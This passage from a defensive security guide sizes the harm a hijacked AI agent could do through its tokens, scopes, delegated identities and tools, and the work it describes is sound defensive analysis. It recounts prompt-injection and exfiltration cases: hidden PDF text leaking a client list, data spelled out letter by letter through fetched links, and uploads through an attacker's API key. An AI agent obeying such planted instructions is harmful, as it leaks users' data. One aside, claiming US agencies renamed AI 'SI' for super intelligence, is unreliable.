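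These descriptions are also harder to compare than scopes, because each API decides what its fields mean. For example, "write" might include reading in some APIs but not others. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, so the analyst has to read the API's own documentation. RFC 9396 also gives clients no standard way to discover which descriptions a service accepts, so developers have to arrange this separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a way for clients to look this up.

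### How long tokens last

The examples in both standards use access tokens that expire after one hour, though a real provider may choose a different period. Expiry limits how long a stolen access token is useful, but it does not limit a hijacked agent in the same way, because the surrounding program keeps renewing the token. For the retailer's mailbox tool, the attacker's access ends when someone disables the agent or revokes the refresh token.

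Even revocation may not take effect everywhere at once. Some services verify an access token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. Suppose Ben's mail provider works this way, and an attacker copies a newly issued one-hour token just before the retailer revokes access at minute 30. The copied token could work until about minute 90, about an hour after the agent stops.

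Refresh tokens can also permit more than the current access token. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user approves access to a calendar and to contacts. The client first requests an access token for only the calendar. The refresh token still covers everything the user approved, so the client later uses it to get a token for the contacts. An analyst who examined only the first access token would miss the access to contacts. The inventory therefore needs to include the scopes and services the user originally approved, as well as those in the current token.

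Refresh tokens are likely to become more common as agents take on longer tasks. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that an agent may work across several systems and continue long after the user first interacts with it. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol explains how clients can request refresh tokens for this kind of work. It requires clients to keep the tokens confidential and allows the authorization server to refuse to issue them.

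### How Model Context Protocol clients choose scopes

Under the protocol's current specification, clients should request only the scopes they need, but the specified procedure for choosing scopes can still produce a token with every scope a server offers.

Suppose an agent connects to a wiki server that offers the scopes `wiki:read`, `wiki:edit` and `wiki:admin`. The agent's client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it. The refusal should list the scopes the request requires. If it lists only `wiki:read`, the client asks for that scope alone. If it lists none, the client asks for every scope in the `scopes_supported` field of the server's published description.

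In the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use. If the server's developer has published all three scopes, the client requests all three, including `wiki:admin`. The Security Best Practices document lists publishing every scope as a common mistake and notes that it increases the blast radius of a stolen token. It defends the client's behaviour because a general-purpose client cannot interpret each server's scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide. That is reasonable when the user reads the consent screen carefully and can refuse individual scopes. When the user just clicks "approve", the wiki developer's mistake results in a token with all three scopes.

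A client can also gain scopes later. Suppose it starts with `wiki:read` and an employee asks the agent to correct a page. The server refuses the edit and lists `wiki:edit` as the required scope. The client then requests both scopes, and the employee approves. The server may also list scopes the edit doesn't require, because the protocol's guidance lets it add related scopes or ones the client is likely to need soon. If someone hijacks the agent a month later, the attacker can edit any page the employee is allowed to edit.

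A missing scope may not stop a hijacked agent, because attempting a forbidden action may lead the client to request the scope. If an employee must approve the request, the attacker has to persuade or mislead that employee. If the agent acts for itself, there may be no user to ask, and the authorization server's policy determines whether the scope is granted. The analyst should include in the blast radius any scope the server would grant without a person's approval.

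The rules do not apply to every server. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and a server that communicates with its client through a local program connection should take its credentials from the environment instead. A key stored there may have no OAuth scopes, in which case S does not limit it and the analyst has to work out what it permits from the principal's rights and the resource's policy.

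### The Vertex AI default service agent

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems. When a customer deployed an agent on its Agent Engine, the agent ran by default with the identity of a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages. In March 2026, *Double Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described what that account could reach. Unit 42 deployed a test agent, obtained the service agent's credential and used it to make requests.

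The credential could list and read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. A project may hold data unrelated to the agent, such as backups or exported customer records. The storage permissions the researchers reported covered reading and listing but not changing or deleting. The harm would depend on what the customer keeps in the project. A company that runs the agent in a separate project would expose much less than one that keeps all its data in the same project as the agent.

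The researchers also reached Google's own material. They downloaded software images from restricted repositories that an ordinary customer account could not open, including images that form the core of the Vertex AI engine, and found the names of others they had not known about. They could also read storage buckets in the project Google had created to run their agent. One file there mentioned another restricted bucket, but Google's system blocked their attempt to open it.

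The token also carried scopes for Google Workspace, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The customer could not edit these scopes, but they were unusable because Google does not grant the service agent the matching Workspace permissions by default.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026) had examined the same default account two months earlier in *Double Agent*, written for the security company XM Cyber. They found that the account could also read the agent's chat sessions and stored memories. They found the opposite mismatch in a separate Vertex AI service, which runs a tool called Ray. The service agent's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but its own token lacked the scope to request them, so the requests failed. The token could still read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

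Google Cloud handles a principal's rights and a resource's policy largely through one system of permissions, so a single column can show both:

| Target | Scope | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bucket in the customer's project | Yes | Yes | Readable |
| Google's restricted software images | Yes | Yes | Downloadable |
| Google's further restricted bucket | Yes | No | Refused |
| Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Yes | No | Unusable |
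| Tokens for other service accounts, in the Ray service | No | Yes | Blocked |

An analyst who read only the scopes would have wrongly reported that an attacker could open the company's email. In the Ray case, an analyst who read only the permissions would have wrongly reported that an attacker could act as other service accounts. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* made a similar overstatement when it reported "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. Unit 42 used that word for read access to the customer's buckets. In Google's own environment, the researchers found one bucket they could not open, and Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images.

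Deleting the Workspace scopes from the inventory would be the opposite error. Suppose an administrator later gives the service agent permission to read a set of Drive folders for a new reporting feature. The token already has the Drive scope, so a hijacked agent can read those folders immediately. Nobody has edited the agent or seen a consent screen, so a review that runs only when the agent changes would miss the new access. The analyst should keep an entry for each dormant scope, note which permission is missing, and ask the cloud team to report any request to grant it. The same applies to a dormant permission, such as the one in the Ray case, which would become usable if someone widened the token's scope.

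Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended". After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with a custom service account that has only the permissions their agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process that Unit 42 tested, so a new deployment may behave differently. A customer with an older agent can see which account it uses in the project's settings. If it is the default one, the first thing to check is what else the project's buckets contain.

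## Whose authority the agent uses: the user's, its own or its maker's

A token's effective permission depends partly on the principal's rights, so the choice of principal helps determine the blast radius. For each tool, a developer can usually have the agent use the current user's delegated token, a service account shared with other programs, an identity created for that agent alone, or the credentials of the person who built the agent.

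Suppose the retailer's wiki has 12,000 pages, and the agent needs the 2,000 that cover products and returns. Farah, who works in customer support, can open 3,000 pages. Ben can open 5,000, including his team's performance reviews. A wiki administrator and the backup program's service account can each open all 12,000. An attacker hijacks the agent during an employee's session, using instructions planted on a web page that the agent fetches.

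| Principal for the wiki tool | Pages exposed in Farah's session | Pages exposed in an administrator's session |
|---|---|---|
| The employee in session | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| The backup program's service account | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| An identity for this agent alone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ben, who built the agent | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The dedicated identity exposes the fewest pages only because someone limited it to 2,000. If an administrator had given it access to the whole wiki to save time, it would be as dangerous as the backup account. Using Ben's credentials is a problem even when nobody hijacks the agent, because Farah could ask it for a colleague's performance review.

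### The on-behalf-of flow

The retailer's wiki tool acts as the employee in session. It does this through an on-behalf-of flow, in which a service trades a user's token for another token so that it can call a further service for that user. The trade is necessary because the token Farah sends to the agent has the agent's server as its audience, and the wiki should reject it. The flow has five steps:

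1. Farah signs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token for the agent's server.
2. Her browser sends this token to the agent's server along with her question. The server checks the token's signature, expiry and audience.
3. The agent's server sends Farah's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity with its own credential, and asks for a token that can read the wiki.
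4. The authorization server checks that Farah's token is valid and that this agent may act for her. It then issues a short-lived token for the wiki.
5. The agent's server sends the new token to the wiki, which returns only pages that Farah can open.

The standard for the trade in steps 3 and 4 is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), published in 2020. It calls Farah's token the `subject_token`. The agent's server can also send an `actor_token`, which identifies the party that will use the new token. The new token might contain these fields:

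```
{
  "sub": "farah@retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://wiki.retailer.example",
  "scope": "pages:read",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person whose rights apply, and the `act` field identifies the party acting for her. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the token contains only Farah's identity, so the wiki cannot tell the agent from Farah. In the standard's examples, a request with only the subject token leads to impersonation, and one that also includes an actor token leads to delegation.

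If the wiki checks only `sub`, a hijacked agent can read the same 3,000 pages either way. Delegation helps when the wiki has rules about actors, such as one that stops any agent from opening performance reviews. It also helps after an attack, because the logs separate Farah's own requests from the agent's. The retailer can also block the agent without locking Farah out.

If the agent passes the task to a second agent, that agent can trade the token again. The second agent then becomes the current actor, and the first appears in a nested `act` field. Under RFC 8693, the receiving service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the nested fields record the chain without narrowing anyone's access.

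Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes a design in which a company's backend exchanges employees' tokens on the agent's behalf. An attacker who controls only the agent's choice of tools gets the rights of the employee in that session. Stevens warns that an attacker who controls the backend, or can add a credential to its registration, can act as any recently active employee at the company's own servers.

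### Microsoft's application permissions and Google's domain-wide delegation

Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, has two kinds of permission that can share a name. The delegated permission `Mail.Read` lets a program read the mailbox of the user who signed in. The application permission `Mail.Read` lets a program read every mailbox in the organisation with no user signed in, unless an administrator restricts it to particular mailboxes. If an inventory at a company with 900 mailboxes lists only `Mail.Read`, a reader can't tell whether the agent can read one mailbox or all 900.

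An Entra token lists delegated permissions in its `scp` field and application permissions in its `roles` field. An administrator must approve application permissions, but users can often approve delegated ones. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow works only with delegated permissions. It uses an older OAuth extension instead of RFC 8693, and its tokens record the calling program's ID in a separate field instead of `act`.

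In Google Workspace, domain-wide delegation lets a service account act as any user in the organisation. An administrator enters the account's ID and a list of scopes. A program with the account's key can then sign a request that contains any employee's email address, and Google returns a token for that employee. The employee doesn't sign in or see a consent screen. The administrator's grant lists scopes but not users, so someone who stole the key could read every employee's mail. Despite its name, domain-wide delegation is closer to what RFC 8693 calls impersonation.

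What a hijacked agent can do with domain-wide delegation depends on which component fills in the employee's address. If the tool's server always uses the address of the employee in session, the attacker gets that employee's mail, but if the model supplies the address, the attacker can have it enter the finance director's and get that mail instead. The two tools would look identical in an inventory that recorded only the service account and its scopes.

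### Confining a session or confining the agent

A user's token confines each session to one person's rights, which the wiki enforces with its existing rules. If Farah leaves and the retailer closes her account, the agent can no longer act for her. But her rights may be broader than her job requires, for example if she still has access from a previous role. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accumulated access rights as an old problem that agents are likely to make worse, because they work faster than people and can try many routes to a goal. Farah might never open 2,500 of the 3,000 pages she can access, but a hijacked agent could search all of them.

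The analysis should record the worst case, an administrator's session that exposes 12,000 pages, rather than an average. Suppose one session in 50 belongs to an administrator and the rest belong to people with Farah's access. A random hijacked session then exposes 3,180 pages on average (0.98 × 3,000 + 0.02 × 12,000). But an attacker who has planted instructions on a web page can wait for the agent to fetch it again, and over 100 hijacked sessions there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one belongs to an administrator (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the retailer made administrators use a second, ordinary account for talking to the agent, the worst case would fall to Ben's 5,000 pages.

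A service account can have fewer permissions than any employee's account, because the agent needs less access than a person does. But the agent uses the same account for every user, and nothing in its requests to the wiki identifies Farah, so the wiki cannot apply her limits. If 300 of the 2,000 pages the agent can read contain supplier prices that Farah is not allowed to see, she can get them by asking the agent. The account also tends to gain permissions over time, because each new task adds some that are then available during every other task.

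Sharing the account with another program makes this worse. The account's permissions have to cover both programs' work, its logs mix their requests, and the retailer cannot disable it during an attack without also stopping the backups. NIST and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend a separate identity for each agent. NIST adds that this identity should be bound to that of the user or system operating the agent.

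Delegation can combine the advantages of both approaches if the receiving system checks the actor's rights as well as the user's. The wiki would return a page only if Farah and the agent are both allowed to open it. Her session would then expose 1,700 pages, and an administrator's would expose 2,000. The wiki's software has to support this check, and an analyst shouldn't assume it does just because the token contains an `act` field.

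Some tasks have no user whose token the agent could use. The retailer's agent answers customers' emails at night, when no employee is signed in. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* explains that an agent started by an event, such as a new email, cannot ask anyone to sign in, so somebody has to configure its credentials beforehand. Ideally, the agent would act with the authority of the customer who wrote the email, because it could then open only that customer's record. But an email address is poor proof of identity, so the retailer would have to make customers sign in first.

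### Copilot Studio and the maker's credentials

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker. A tool in the agent can connect to another system with either the maker's credentials or the user's.

BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives an example of an agent that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a project tracker. The maker connects it through their own Jira account and makes it available to everyone in the company's Slack workspace, including guest subcontractors. Through the agent, the subcontractors can read tickets they couldn't open themselves. An attacker who hijacked the agent through a document or web page would have the same access, and could use any other tool the maker had connected this way.

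BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, reports that Copilot Studio "often" selects the maker's credentials by default when someone sets up a tool. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, one of its researchers, put it more strongly in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, saying that Copilot Studio defaults to the maker's credentials, so an agent can in effect reach whatever its maker can. He added that the controls that would contain the damage are all opt-in, including policies on which connectors an agent may combine, approval for new environments, and auditing of what an agent did with data.

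Microsoft warns in its documentation that when a maker adds a tool with personal credentials, the agent uses those credentials no matter who is asking, which could lead to "oversharing of data or capabilities".

The default may differ between tools, though. In a January post on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) described the opposite experience. He wanted colleagues to get data from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, through his own read-only account. This didn't work until he changed the tool's "credentials to use" setting to "maker-provided credentials". One forum post is weak evidence about a product's defaults, but it is a good reason to check the setting on each tool. It also shows why makers choose to provide their own credentials, since their colleagues then don't each need an account with the right access.

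Microsoft has built a control that lets administrators block makers' credentials, but its release date has moved. An early notice, which itelio reposted, gave 30 October 2025 for general availability. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) still listed the control as in development, with release planned for August, and a later notice on itelio's site gave 25 August. The control is off by default, so its release changes nothing for organisations that don't turn it on.

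When the block is on, a tool can use only the credentials of the person using the agent. An agent that starts when an email arrives has no such user, so its tools have no credentials they can use. Administrators can apply the block to particular environments, so a company could put its event-driven agents in a separate environment without the block and examine their credentials more closely.

A maker can create much the same exposure by typing a key into one of the agent's actions, even if the agent isn't set to use the maker's credentials. Microsoft (2026) lists such hard-coded keys among risky agent settings and recommends moving them to Azure Key Vault, its store for secrets. Moving a key there makes it harder to steal, but everyone who uses the agent still acts through the same key.

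The retailer's mailbox tool, which runs on Ben's account, has the same weakness on a different platform.

### Entra Agent ID

An agent with its own identity doesn't necessarily have its own credential. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) found that one credential can authenticate hundreds of agent identities in Microsoft's framework.

In the framework, a blueprint holds the configuration and credentials for a group of agents. Entra creates a blueprint principal to represent the blueprint in each tenant (an organisation's own directory in Entra) that uses it. The blueprint principal can create up to 250 agent identities in that tenant. Each agent identity can also have an agent user, an account that, unlike a service account, can have a mailbox or join a Teams channel.

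To act as one of the agents, a program makes two requests. First it sends Entra the blueprint's secret and the ID of the agent identity it wants, and receives a token for the blueprint principal. Then it sends this token as proof of authority and receives a token for the agent identity, which it can use to call Microsoft's services. Someone who holds the secret can put a different ID in the first request and act as a different agent.

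One blueprint can therefore control up to 501 principals in a single tenant: 250 agent identities, 250 agent users and the blueprint principal. An ordinary program registered in Entra has only one principal per tenant. Few blueprints will be near that limit, but Datadog Security Labs points out that the exposure grows as an organisation uses a blueprint to create more agents and gives them more permissions.

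Entra doesn't display some of those permissions on the agent identities that have them. A blueprint can define a set of delegated permissions as inheritable, and once an administrator grants them to the blueprint principal, all of the blueprint's agent identities have them too. Entra adds the inherited scopes when it issues a token, so an analyst who looked up only the agent identity could wrongly conclude that it had no delegated permissions. The analyst has to check what the blueprint makes inheritable and what the administrator granted to the blueprint principal, or read the scopes in a token that Entra has issued.

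The design does have a security benefit, because nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity, so an attacker who gains control of one cannot plant a key there for later use. Entra also stops administrators from giving agents some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator. They can still assign others, such as Global Reader and Exchange Administrator, which manages the organisation's mail system.

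Blueprints can also connect separate companies. If the retailer used agents built from a software vendor's blueprint, the credential would be in the vendor's tenant. An attacker who added a secret to the blueprint there could act as the retailer's agents. Datadog Security Labs compares this to the Midnight Blizzard breach, in which attackers compromised a program registered in one tenant and gained elevated privileges in another. Datadog's report describes a design risk, not an actual attack.

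A hijacked agent's blast radius depends partly on where its software keeps the blueprint's secret. If a separate server holds the secret and always requests the same agent identity, the hijacked agent has only that identity. If the secret is stored in a container where the agent can run code, the attacker may be able to copy it and act as every agent built from the blueprint. The inventory should then list all of those identities as principals.

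### Delegation between agents

Choosing whose authority an agent uses gets harder when one agent gives work to another. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) studied whether existing software and standards can limit a hijacked agent to the authority delegated to it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents.

They considered four attacks, in which an attacker misuses authority that an agent legitimately holds, replays a stolen token, gains permissions beyond the agent's task, or compromises a sub-agent that has too much authority. From these they derived eight requirements. For example, every agent's authority should be traceable to a grant from a person, each handover should only be able to narrow that authority, and software outside the model should decide what is permitted.

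They first built a simple system in which the main agent passes one broad bearer token to its sub-agents and the model decides which actions are allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the system met none of the eight requirements. How closely real software resembles this system matters more, so they also examined four widely used frameworks. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol.

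LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. Developers can add their own controls, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three is presented as an authorisation system. They also cite an audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangChain/LangGraph and two other frameworks don't check each tool call's inputs against a policy by default. The Model Context Protocol did better because it restricts each token to one server, which partly protects against replay. But it doesn't narrow authority at each handover between agents or record who delegated to whom.

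The researchers compared nine identity and authorisation standards against the same eight requirements, and none met them all. By their reading, RFC 8693 fully meets the requirement to trace authority to a person, but only partly meets the one about narrowing that authority. A company can configure its authorisation server to issue a narrower token at every exchange, but the standard doesn't require this.

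Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each time an agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only that task and works only for that sub-agent. They simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

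The size of that reduction depends on how small the researchers made the tasks and how large they made the environment. They consider it more important that exposure under the broker depends on the task and doesn't grow with the environment. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried, but a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave the decision to the model.

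These results warrant caution because the researchers tested the broker without a live model, didn't connect it to any of the frameworks, and haven't released the code. They report that it blocks misuse of legitimate authority, but it can do this only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. If a sub-agent's task is to issue refunds of up to $500, an attacker who hijacks it can still refund the wrong people.

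### NIST's identity project

NIST has been working on guidance for these choices since February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, how to set minimum privileges for an agent when its developers cannot fully predict what it will need to do, and whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

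The paper drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published ten principles for agent identity systems in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Ben's mailbox token would not provide a distinct identity. An agent's access should also be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

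NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle, which is consistent with Dantuluri and Sundi's findings. The project is at an early stage, and the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes it as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (US agencies now use "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI") offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST intends to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practice guide with example implementations, so organisations don't yet have tested instructions from NIST for following the principles.

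### Choosing an arrangement for each tool

An agent can use different authority for different tools. Stevens describes an agent with four tool servers and chooses the authority for each separately. The document server receives an on-behalf-of token, so it returns only what the employee could read. The agent queries Google's data warehouse under its own identity, because its tasks need the same fixed set of tables whoever is asking. Each employee signs in to an outside company's ticketing system and consents there, because only the employee can grant access to that account.

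He restricts email the most. The agent can propose a message but never holds a token that could send it. Once an employee approves, the backend gets a token on that employee's behalf and sends the message. As with Ana's drafts, this safeguard depends on the employee reading each message, and NIST warns that frequent approval requests lead to "consent fatigue".

The table below applies this approach to the retailer's tools. Two rows involve changes. The mailbox tool would stop using Ben's account, and large refunds would need an employee's approval.

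| What the tool does | Suitable authority | Retailer's example | What a hijack would still expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads material to which each employee has different access, while an employee is in session | The employee's token, through an on-behalf-of flow | Wiki search | Everything that employee can open, which is the whole wiki if an administrator is in session |
| Runs when no employee is signed in | An identity for this agent alone | Shared mailbox | All mail in the support mailbox, and sending from its address |
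| Needs the same data whoever is asking | An identity for this agent alone, limited to the necessary tables | Customer database | Any customer's record, within the tool's limits |
| Takes a serious action that can wait for approval | The approver's token, held by a separate service | Refunds above a chosen amount | Whatever the attacker can persuade the approver to accept |
| Takes routine actions automatically | An identity for this agent alone, with limits set by the receiving system | Small refunds | Repeated actions, each within the limit |
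| Uses a personal account at another company | The user's token, after consent at that company | None | Whatever the user's consent covers in that account |
| Opens only public material | None | Web fetch | Nothing through a credential, provided that the container has no service account attached |

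## Sizing the harm from write, send and delete actions

Once the analyst knows what each tool could do and on whose authority, they estimate how bad each outcome would be. This depends on the kind of action, whether anyone could undo it, and how many times an attacker could repeat it before someone stopped the agent.

### Seven classes of action

For each action, the analyst asks who, if anyone, can undo it, how fast, and which people outside the organisation it affects. The retailer's agent has no tool for running code or changing permissions, so the rows for those actions use a coding agent as the example.

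| Action | Example | Can anyone undo it? | Who outside is affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy 100 customer records | No. Nobody can take back what the attacker has copied | The customers |
| Write | Change delivery addresses | Yes, if the database keeps the old values. An administrator might need hours | Customers whose parcels go astray |
| Send outside | Email a false invoice from the support address | No. Staff can only send a correction | Everyone who receives it |
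| Delete | Erase customer records, if the database key permits it | Only from a backup that the same key can't delete. Hours or days | Customers with open orders |
| Spend | Issue a $500 refund | Sometimes. The payment company may be able to stop it before the money arrives | Customers waiting for genuine refunds |
| Run code | Run a script on a developer's computer | It depends on the script | It depends on the script |
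| Change permissions | Give the attacker's account access to a code repository | Yes, in minutes once an administrator notices, but the attacker keeps any copies | Anyone who uses the code |

The classes overlap. The retailer's database tool has no delete function, but an attacker could still destroy 100 records by overwriting them with blanks. The harm from running code and changing permissions is the hardest to size because both allow further actions. If a tool runs code, the analyst should assume the worst that any program could do from the computer where the code runs, using the credentials stored there.

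At a workshop for about 140 experts, NIST collected similar ideas for classifying tools, including whether a tool can write, how severe the harm could be and whether it is reversible. Participants also asked whether an action's effects linger or compound. The effects of changing a delivery address do both, because every later order goes to the wrong place until someone corrects the address.

Some teams may want to rank outcomes by a single score. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale the company used to grade its coding agent's actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The analyst should keep the answers from the table beside the score, because two outcomes could both score 7 even if the team can repair one itself and needs an outside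 provider to repair the other.

### Tools that read and also send

The retailer's web fetch tool can send data out, even though it appears to be read-only. To open a page, it sends the page's address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. A hijacked agent could look up a customer, add the customer's name and phone number to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and fetch it. The attacker could then read the details in the site's log, even if the page were blank.

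If each address carried 2,000 characters, the attacker would receive 3.6 million characters in 30 minutes (2,000 × 60 × 30), or 36,000 records of 100 characters each.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, even if it only loads an image or gives the user a link to click. He also collects cases in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that white text hidden in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a company's client list into a web search. The search tool accepted web addresses as queries, so the list went to the attacker's site. In another case, from May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. When the user opened an email containing images hosted on an outside site, the requests for those images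 could give an attacker download links to the user's files.

A fetch tool sends data out even though it changes nothing, so an accurate read-only label can still be misleading. The Model Context Protocol's separate label for tools that contact outside systems is more relevant to this risk.

Restricting the addresses a tool may open can greatly reduce how much data it leaks. Anthropic limited the fetch tool in its Claude chat app to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages the tool had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, one page at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. At one letter per fetch, the retailer's tool would leak only 1,800 letters in 30 minutes, though that is still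 more than enough for a password.

An agent restricted to approved destinations can still leak data if an attacker can receive it at any one of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, so researchers at Prompt Armor had the agent upload files there using an attacker's API key, which let the attacker collect them later. Google's Antigravity code editor allowed connections to a site where anyone can create a page that logs incoming requests. The analyst should check whether an outsider could receive data at each approved site.

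### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Harm often requires several tools. For example, a hijacked agent might look up a record with one tool and send it out with another. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers similarly say that an email search tool can't be called safe or dangerous without knowing what other tools the agent has.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for one such combination. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

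- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images controlled by an attacker to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

The mailbox tool alone lets the retailer's agent receive mail from strangers, open old messages and send new ones. Removing the tool's send function would not stop a hijacked agent from leaking data, because the agent could also send data out through web fetch.

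Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, the rule says, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context window, it should not operate autonomously. It needs at least human approval or another reliable means of validation.

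The retailer's agent has all three properties. To follow the rule, the retailer could remove A by accepting email only from trusted senders. It could remove B by taking away the database, the mail archive, the wiki and the payments key, though the agent could then do little useful work. Or it could restrict C by requiring approval for every message, refund and record change, and by preventing the agent from fetching addresses it constructs itself.

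Accepting only trusted senders would make a hijack less likely but leave the blast radius unchanged. Restricting B or C shrinks it.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the retailer removed web fetch and all outgoing mail, the agent would pass Willison's test, but a malicious email could still make it overwrite customer records or issue refunds. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and credits Meta with closing it by including changes of state in C.

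In a later objection to Meta's rule, simonw (2025) noted that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) can do harm even without private data. For example, a research agent that reads the web and fills in forms could post abuse or make false bookings in its owner's name.

The rule also permits an agent with B and C to work unsupervised on production systems if its developers filter out untrusted input. Such an agent can still destroy data by mistake. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege.

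Persistent memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to each session separately. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that an injected instruction saved in an agent's memory loads again in every later session. A session with only B and C could therefore start with an attacker's text already in it.

Neither test measures the size of the harm. An agent that can refund $5 and one that can refund $5,000 get the same result on both.

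### Which safeguards reduce the estimate

Enforced limits, such as the $500 cap on refunds, reduce the estimate by the amount of harm they block, but instructions in the prompt don't reduce it.

Some enforced limits block only one kind of harm. Willison describes Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI made available in ChatGPT in June 2026, as restricting outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. With it on, an analyst could lower the estimate for data theft but not for manipulated answers, because malicious text can still reach the model. A sandbox confines an agent's process to certain files and network destinations, but McKerchar notes that it does not prevent misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its job, so it would not change the estimate for fraudulent refunds.

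Human approval limits harm only to the extent that the approver can see what the action will do. Suppose an employee must approve each refund, and the screen shows only "Refund for order 4471". The employee can't tell that the agent is about to refund $500 on a $20 order. Approval would be a better check if the screen showed the order total, the refund amount and the account receiving the money. OpenAI applies this idea in Safe Url, a feature that tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

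Approvers can miss harm even when a command is clearly dangerous. In a study Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people might be more careful with their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. But its usage data fits the finding, since users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

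Even a careless approver slows an attacker down. If each approval takes 30 seconds, an employee who approves every fraudulent request for 30 minutes would let through 60 refunds of $500, costing the retailer $30,000. This limit disappears if the employee can click "don't ask again". According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of its coding agent's users had either done that for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. The approval step must also run outside the agent. McKerchar recommends binding each approval cryptographically to one request, so that a hijacked agent can't simulate an approval or reuse an old one.

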